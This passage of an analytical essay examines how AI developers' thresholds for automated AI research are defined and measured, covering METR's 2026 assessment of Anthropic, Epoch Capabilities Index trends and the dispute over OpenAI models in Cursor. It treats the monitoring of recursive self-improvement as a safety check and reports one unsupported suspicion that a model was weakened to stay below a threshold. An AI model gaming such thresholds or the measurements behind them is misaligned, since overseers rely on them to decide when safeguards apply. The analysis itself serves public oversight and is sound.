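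### Would a time-horizon limit be better?

The post proposes that OpenAI should halt when a model's METR time horizon crosses two months, and that an independent body should decide when this has happened. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The post concedes that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. It assumed that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, which left around two years to prepare.

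A limit of this kind is more definite than "superhuman" or "generational", but it would be difficult to measure. Two months is about 350 working hours, and testers would need many tasks of roughly that length, along with skilled people to attempt them. Most of METR's evidence about a model's horizon comes from well-defined tasks, which may be easier for AI than open-ended research. An independent judge would have few established methods to use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework for AI, warned that recursive self-improvement has no agreed method of evaluation. Under that proposal, a government centre would develop one later with the companies it would be evaluating.

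A field-wide acceleration is easier to detect with the time-horizon limit than with a strict reading of OpenAI's lagging indicator, because the limit does not require tracing progress to its source. A better model has a longer horizon wherever the ideas behind it came from.

The proposed limit for OpenAI measures how capable a model is, not how fast the field is moving. Going from a horizon of one week to eight weeks takes three doublings, or 10.5 months if each doubling takes 3.5 months. If the whole field became twice as fast, it would take a little over five months. OpenAI would have to halt at the same capability in both cases, but would have half as much time to prepare in the second. An independent body could detect the acceleration by testing the best models from every developer and tracking how quickly the longest horizon grew. The proposed limit doesn't require anyone to measure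 the frontier in this way.

A limit on OpenAI's models would not apply to other developers' models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for capability thresholds that leading developers would share. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Shared thresholds would put the same duties on rivals that agreed to them, but those duties would still depend on how capable each developer's models were, not on how quickly the field had advanced.

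## Anthropic's threshold and the outside assessment of 2026

Anthropic's threshold requires a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's Critical level. According to Cotra's summary of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, automated research plausibly caused the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

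Anthropic's baseline comes from a fixed past period, so a gradual acceleration can't go unnoticed as it could with Google's "historical rates". The word "expect" means Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the doubling to appear in its test scores.

The policy is less precise about whose progress counts. "The pace of AI progress" could mean Anthropic's pace or the whole field's, and Cotra's wording of the automation condition doesn't require the AI to be Claude. In practice, Anthropic has applied the threshold to itself. Its November filing refers to "our overall rate of progress", and when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, it asked whether using that one model internally had doubled its own progress. On this reading, a doubling of the field's pace would count only to the extent that it raised Anthropic's pace.

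### How the estimates rose during 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

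METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since, including the results of its own tests. Other outsiders had little chance of checking the conclusion this way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

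METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation. A company can double its pace of research while people still direct all of it, and the second part of Anthropic's threshold is meant to cover that case.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR compared the public version with a private one and with other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR released its review on 5 November, more than two months after Anthropic's report.

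Anthropic also gave estimates in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collects several of these estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each one compares Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace.

| Document | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace | 95% interval |
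|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | – |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | 1.88 | 1.62–2.28 |

The estimate rose by about a quarter in less than two months, partly because later analyses included newer models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it had data on models Anthropic had not yet released.

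### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff conducted their assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They asked how much faster Anthropic's capabilities were growing, how much of the increase was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop a further acceleration. Anthropic let them see benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, records of how efficient its methods had become, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

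The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

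A year of fast growth doesn't prove that the underlying pace has changed. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model scores 9 points above the trend. The gain for that year is 19 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. The two cases can be told apart only by the scores of later models, which go back to rising by 10 points a year after a single jump but keep rising by 19 after a change of pace.

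Anthropic had described its progress as a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could still support that description, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased models don't fit it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic accepted that its scores were now "better modeled by a change of slope than the one-time jump". An outside group that tracked only public releases would have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic could.

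METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate highly uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Using non-public evidence as well, METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

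The 80% figure affects how far Anthropic is from its threshold. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. A strict reader of the policy might want AI alone to double the pace, which would require a total pace of 2.25. But "plausibly attributable" is loose, and a total pace of 2 that is mostly due to AI seems to satisfy it.

METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. If a rival used its own AI to discover a better training method and Anthropic adopted it, the benefit would appear in Anthropic's scores but not in the share attributed to Anthropic's use of AI. The attribution could therefore miss some AI assistance from outside Anthropic that the measurement of pace includes.

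METR gave much less weight to the roughly twelvefold productivity gain that users of Anthropic's best internal model had reported. The figure came from informal Slack polls in October and was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Interviewees told METR that AI was helping researchers much more than replacing them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

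### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

A twelvefold uplift and a 1.9-fold increase in pace look hard to reconcile. Cotra tried to calculate how much faster researchers must be working if AI has roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Her first step leads to the estimate given earlier, that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to make up the whole difference:

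required speed-up in methods = 2 + (computing power's share of progress ÷ methods' share)

The answer is 3 when the shares are equal and 2.5 when methods account for two-thirds of progress. Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the true acceleration may be less than a doubling and AI may not have caused all of it.

The second step converts the speed-up in methods into an uplift in labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research output depends on the square root of labour, and the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

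Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work to find. Hiring and new chips offset this at the old pace, but the number of human researchers still grows at roughly the old rate. AI therefore has to supply more and more of the extra work to keep progress at its new speed. She thinks the required uplift might be about 10 after several months of fast progress, but she calls this very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

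Cotra uses an uplift of 10 to mean that each researcher gets through ten days' work in a day, as if everything they did had sped up, including reading and thinking. This is a larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour accounted for two-thirds of research output and experimental compute for one-third, the uplift before diminishing returns would be 2.8 to 5.2. With those weights reversed, it would be 8 to 27. Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported. This agreement shouldn't add much confidence, because her range is wide and METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

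Thomas Kwa, also at METR, based a different calculation on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa (2026) concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if each line of code was as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Under Cotra's assumptions, a labour uplift of exactly 2 would make methods improve 1.4 times as fast. If methods account for 60% of progress, as in the model used earlier, the overall pace would rise by only about a quarter.

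Kwa's assumption about code quality has since become harder to believe. In the three months to September, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Compared with the earlier figure of 8, that would mean output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. It is much more likely that the code has become wordier or less valuable per line, or that Anthropic changed how it counts.

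Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, since better models would speed up researchers again. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR found no sign of a shortage of chips, data or new ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

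### How far to trust the estimate

The obvious weakness of METR's assessment is that outsiders can't check most of it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

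Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider cannot tell which one explains a particular redaction.

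The missing evidence probably supports METR's conclusions to some extent. Before seeing it, the team would have found a clear acceleration surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends so much on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in a twofold speed-up after they saw the internal data. But they still disagreed among themselves, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

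METR also depended on Anthropic for help interpreting the evidence. The two Anthropic employees who worked with it most closely collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback on the findings. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. That would let a second group check the evidence without publishing it for rivals to read.

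AECI may also not reflect overall progress, because it concentrates on tasks with answers that software or another model can grade. Developers can train their models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do messier work, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing. METR limits its headline estimate to well-specified tasks for this reason, but Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in capabilities overall.

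The index could also err in the other direction, since METR says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Tests also become less informative as models approach a perfect score, because they can't show how much better the next model is. METR reports that Mythos 5.2 nearly saturates one of Anthropic's long research tasks, while earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters of it.

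The estimate also depends on its baseline, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, or 1.9 times as fast. The policy calls for a baseline of the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 12 points, the current pace is only about 1.6 times the baseline. But AI may already have been helping by the middle of 2025, before METR's earlier period ended. In that case the old rate includes some AI assistance, and the comparison understates AI's effect.

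METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration, despite Anthropic's rising spending on chips. The public can't see the data behind that judgment, but a rough calculation supports it. In the model used earlier, computing power accounts for 40% of progress. To raise the overall pace to 1.9 times its earlier rate, with methods improving no faster than before, computing power's contribution would have to grow 3.25 times as fast. Training compute normally grows four- to fivefold a year, so it would have had to grow about a hundredfold in a year. Even if computing power accounted for 85% of progress, training compute would have had to grow about twentyfold.

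That calculation doesn't rule out the possibility that extra chips for experiments or a larger research staff also made methods improve faster, and METR says it may have underestimated factors other than AI. Such factors would reduce AI's share of the acceleration but not the total.

### The determination of November

While METR finished its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about the risks it faced. On 2 November, it wrote in an updated prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not on current models. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

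Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). In the system card, the company judged that its use of the model was not doubling the pace of its AI research. METR had tested an early version and thought the model probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research, but was not certain.

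Mowshowitz objected strongly to the judgement about acceleration. The card's estimate was 1.88, and 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or higher. He argued that a company with these results can't confidently say it is below 2.

The objection is sound for the overall pace, but the card assessed only how much one model contributes. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, while Anthropic's fastest progress also reflects the newer Model 4. Mowshowitz also suspects that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the threshold, because the early version that METR tested was better at AI research. He offers no other evidence, and a developer can have other reasons for changing a model before release.

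The dispute does show that any numerical threshold also needs a rule for how sure a company must be that it has been crossed. If the margin of error stayed proportionally the same as in the Mythos 5.2 card, a company that acted as soon as it couldn't rule out a doubling would act at an estimate of about 1.65. One that waited until it could rule out anything lower than 2 would act at about 2.3. Anthropic's estimates moved from at least 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks, so the choice between those two rules could easily shift the arrival of safeguards by months.

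On 10 November, the day after the release, Anthropic updated its prospectus again and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, much the same grounds it had used eight days earlier to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Since an expected doubling is enough under the policy, Anthropic presumably became more confident in its forecast, or more willing to act on it.

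The forecast was necessary because the measurements come late. Anthropic told investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred", and that this could happen again. Testing each new model before release would not have solved the problem, because no released model had met the threshold when Anthropic made its determination. Defenders of per-developer thresholds can fairly say that this one worked without such a model, because Anthropic had defined it in terms of pace and expectation.

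Anthropic's response once the threshold is crossed is less settled. In February it dropped its promise to stop training automatically when a model outpaces its safeguards and adopted more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the prospectus of 2 November it said it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in charge of developing its most advanced models. It didn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations safely without meaningful human oversight. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood against its policy, together with unspecified "new steps" on safety and security.

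The determination and METR's assessment cover only Anthropic. Neither measures how fast OpenAI or Google was progressing in October, or how much Anthropic's discoveries had helped them. OpenAI could have sped up by the same factor of 1.9 and still been far short of the fivefold pace in its definition of Critical.

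## Measuring the speed of the whole frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI can help to determine whether the rest of the field has sped up along with Anthropic, because it covers models from many developers. Epoch AI publishes the data behind it, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

### From many benchmarks to one score

A single benchmark can't show a long trend because models pass too quickly through the range between 0% and 100%, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains.

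The ECI joins 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. Models that have taken several of the tests show which ones are harder, which makes it possible to compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard tests. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's capability is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty, measured on the same scale, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%.

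Epoch AI first adjusts the raw scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for faulty questions where it knows how common they are. For example, an early version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43%. For some benchmarks, mostly old ones, Epoch AI relies on scores that the developers reported themselves.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values are arbitrary, and changing them would stretch or shift the scale without affecting whether growth has doubled.

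A more serious objection is that equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. The online essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The formula gives the steps a definite meaning, since on any one benchmark a gain of 10 points always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. But 10 points may be much harder to achieve, or much more useful for research, at one end of the scale than at the other. "Twice as fast" on the ECI therefore describes test results. The essay also notes that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests are not independent of the models they measure.

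### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI measures the frontier's pace by fitting a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. Its September 2026 analysis uses 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They run from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI built ten of the 13, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one, so the frontier's recent pace depends mostly on OpenAI, which METR's assessment did not cover.

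Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration at the frontier. The best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before, an increase of about 90%. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The September 2026 analysis leaves those early models out and separates models by type instead of by date. It found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

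Epoch AI observes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast.

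AI assistance can't explain much of this speedup. Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code before February 2025, and by then the frontier had been advancing at the faster rate for months. The field came close to doubling its pace mainly because people had found a better way to train models. A threshold that counted any doubling could have raised a false alarm, so Anthropic has good reason to require that automated research plausibly be the cause. But this requirement also means that a rising index alone can't show that the threshold has been met.

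### The frontier's pace since GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That gain of 17 points in just under 13 months is a rate of about 16 points a year, 5% faster than the earlier estimate of 15 and 13% faster than the later estimate of 14. Epoch AI's fitted line predicts a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model released on the same day as Astra, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra's score was well within the normal range.

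Before Astra, the pace was even closer to constant. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If AI assistance was speeding up the whole field by mid-2026, the effect was not yet visible in the released models.

The estimated pace changes considerably with the starting point. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. Measuring from GPT-5 Pro instead of GPT-5 leaves out two months in which the record hardly moved, which raises the recent pace from about 16 points a year to 18. The table shows the pace from several starting points, calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

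| Earlier period | Earlier pace (points a year) | Recent period | Recent pace (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After April 2024 | 15 | GPT-5 to Astra | 15.8 | 1.05 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | GPT-5 to Astra | 15.8 | 1.13 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | GPT-5 Pro to Astra | 18.4 | 1.3 |
| October 2023 to October 2025 | 12 | GPT-5 Pro to Astra | 18.4 | 1.5 |
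| Before April 2024 | 8 | GPT-5 to Astra | 15.8 | 2.0 |

The ratios of 1.05 and 1.13 are probably a little low, because their earlier periods overlap with the recent one. The ratio of 2.0 is a poor guide to the effect of AI assistance, because it includes the whole change to reasoning models. A developer that wanted to avoid crossing its threshold could choose 15 points a year as the normal pace, and a critic who wanted to show that the field had already doubled its speed could choose 8.

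Newer models have come out since Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own index, lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among November's releases. Epoch AI does not seem to have published ECI scores for them yet.

### METR's estimate for all developers

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Public scores give a similar ratio, about 1.5, when the period since October 2025 is compared with the two years before it, so METR's result conflicts less with Epoch AI's steady trend than it appears to. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, though, because METR used Anthropic's version of the index.

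METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate of its acceleration. Suppose a company's scores rose by 20 points over two years and then by 19 in a single year, 1.9 times the earlier pace. If the score at the end of the two years was 3 points too low, the true gains were 23 and 16 points, and the ratio drops to 1.4. A random error that large seems unlikely, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, extends only 1.3 points above its central score. But such an interval can't reveal a bias that affects all of a company's models from one period.

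The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Tuning that added the same number of points to every rival model wouldn't affect the rivals' growth, so the number must have changed over time. For example, a rival's real progress might have sped up from 10 to 19 points a year, while tuning added a further 4 points a year before October 2025 and nothing further afterwards. Its measured growth would then have risen from 14 to 19 points a year, or by a factor of 1.4. In that case Anthropic's figure would be the better guide to the whole field, and 1.4 would be too low.

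Anthropic may also have been catching up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. By June 2026, Anthropic had gained 15.6 points and taken the record with Claude Fable 5, while the record had risen by 12.5. Anthropic's pace had increased from about 13 points a year to 22, which is more than the frontier could have gained over the same months. Some difference between the two estimates is therefore expected even if both are accurate.

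It is unclear which unreleased models, if any, the figure of 1.4 includes. If METR combined Anthropic's internal models with only the released models of other companies, it compared Anthropic's latest work with rivals' work from some months earlier and may have underestimated the field. If it left out all unreleased models, it left out the best evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny also reports that the estimate for Anthropic alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, so the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may not mean much.

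### Obstacles to finding the cause

The ECI dates each model by its public release, but the company may have used the model internally for months by then. A constant delay would not affect the measured pace, but a growing one would. Suppose the frontier advances by 20 points in a year while the delay before release grows from two months to five. The index would show only nine months of progress, or 15 points, and could miss an acceleration.

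Measurement is also getting harder as models approach the top of existing tests. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3, from April 2025, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. At the usual rate, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress. Adding new benchmarks can help, but it may also change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in one edition of Epoch AI's data and 153.06 in a later one.

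Even a perfect index could not show why scores were rising faster. Companies have been buying more chips, hiring more researchers and using more AI at the same time, and any of these could be the cause. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation at Anthropic, but that finding doesn't extend to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic has far more data than outsiders do, but Sam McCandlish, who works there, said of AI's effect on the company's research that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL.

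Copying makes it harder still to assign credit. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored 3 points higher than o1-mini had four months earlier. When a good idea spreads like this, one discovery speeds up several companies. If AI helped make the discovery, part of the progress at every company that copied it is due to AI, even at companies that used no AI in their own research.

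Separating these causes would take the same data from several developers:

- index scores for internal models, dated by when training finished
- computing power for training and for experiments, recorded separately
- the number of researchers and how much they use AI agents
- the origin of each major improvement in methods, including whether it came from a rival

With these data, an analyst could compare companies whose computing power grew at similar rates but whose use of AI grew at different rates, and check whether faster progress followed heavier use. Developers could also randomly assign which research projects may use AI. That would measure how much AI speeds up a project, though not how much it speeds up the whole company's progress.

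METR had much of this information for Anthropic, including records that credited progress to particular staff members, but could still do little more than guess at AI's share of the acceleration. It had no other company to compare Anthropic with. Its information was also incomplete. An explainer by Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions about it.

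### The sceptical reading

In September 2026, the technologist and author Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* why the predicted runaway progress was not visible. He thought OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat. Doubt was reasonable given the public evidence at the time, because the ECI was close to its old trend even though developers reported that AI was doing a strikingly large share of their work.

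METR's November findings partly address this. They cover models the public could not have known about, and they make it hard to argue that nothing had changed at Anthropic. They are weaker evidence about the whole field, where the estimate is 1.4 and Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with almost no acceleration. METR's main conclusion is also about well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict a flat result on messier research problems. Nor is a single doubling of pace an intelligence explosion, because an explosion would have to sustain itself.

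The public index may take a long time to show whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI projects that, if the old trend continues, the record score will be about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.4. If the frontier's pace had doubled on the day of Astra's release, the record would be about 176 by then, just inside that interval.

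## Commercial tools and open-weight models used by other developers

Benchmark scores don't show whose AI helped build a model. A developer can get AI help by buying access to another company's models or by downloading open-weight ones. A seller can set conditions and cut off a customer, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Buying research help from a competitor

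AI developers use one another's coding tools. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after learning that OpenAI's technical staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's terms forbade customers to use its models to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI similarly restricts the use of its models' output. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI describes its terms as similar to those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

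Bans of this kind apply most clearly to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies help companies counter it. Other research assistance leaves less evidence. If a coding agent finds a mistake in a rival's training code, the rival's next model may be ready weeks earlier, even though it was not trained on anything the agent wrote.

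Sellers can see only part of this use. A seller could inspect requests as its computers process them, but what it keeps afterwards depends on the contract. Cursor, a coding tool that lets users choose among AI models, attracted programmers partly with its zero-data-retention arrangements, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Under these arrangements, a model's provider doesn't store customers' code after answering a request. That protects trade secrets, but leaves the provider little to examine if it later suspects a customer of breaking its terms.

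When a request comes through a tool like Cursor, the model's provider may not know whose employee sent it. The request's content may not identify the sender either, because a student's code for training a small language model can look much like a frontier developer's. Even a complete record of requests would show only how much help a customer bought. The provider would need the customer's internal data to work out how much faster the customer's models improved as a result.

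### The Cursor dispute

In 2026, Cursor became part of a frontier developer. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, announced a partnership with Cursor in April. The deal gave SpaceX the option to buCursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*). In June, SpaceX decided to buy the company.

By then, according to a SpaceX statement quoted in Fortune (2026), the company's AI arm had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for several months. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In July it released Grok 4.5, which it described as trained alongside Cursor. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceX's own chart showed Grok 4.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Claude models powered a large share of Cursor's usage, so Cursor had helped build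 a competitor to models it relied on heavily. It is unclear how much Cursor's engineers, its data and the rival models available in its tool each contributed.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a cutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted, but said it would not provide any new models before the cutoff. It also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, which was about to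 come out.

The cutoff would have had limited effect. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of the tool's traffic. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or installed OpenAI's Codex extension, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). But features such as autocomplete and background agents would not have worked with a user's own account. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

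In the end, OpenAI didn't cut off access. On 12 November it granted an extension with no stated end date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that its terminal version supported models from Anthropic and Google as well as some open-weight ones. On 2 December, OpenAI, which had at first refused to supply new models, announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Grok Build now offers the most capable models OpenAI sells, the whole GPT-6 family including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

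OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers can use its models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that almost nothing is known about these protections, or about why OpenAI changed its mind. It relays guesses from TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX may have hoped to sign it up as a data-centre customer. Neither company has confirmed these motives. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If so, competing developers depend on one another for chips as well as models.

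### Sold assistance and the seller's threshold

OpenAI's August notice was about contracts and the proper use of Astra, and did not mention research automation. If SpaceX's AI researchers got twice as much done with Astra, OpenAI would be no closer to its High threshold, which counts only help to its own researchers. SpaceX's AI arm had no threshold for research automation when METR compared the frameworks. Even a promise to add safeguards once its own models doubled its pace would not take effect if it bought all its AI assistance, because its own models' contribution would stay at 1, meaning no speedup, however fast it progressed.

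Help that Google sells to outside customers could count towards Google DeepMind's acceleration level. But Google would have to find out how much those customers' research had sped up, which would be very hard without their cooperation.

A threshold on the buyer's total pace would be more reliable because it would include the effect of purchased help. SpaceX would still need a way to determine how much of any speed-up was due to AI, but unlike the sellers, it would have a record of what its researchers bought and used.

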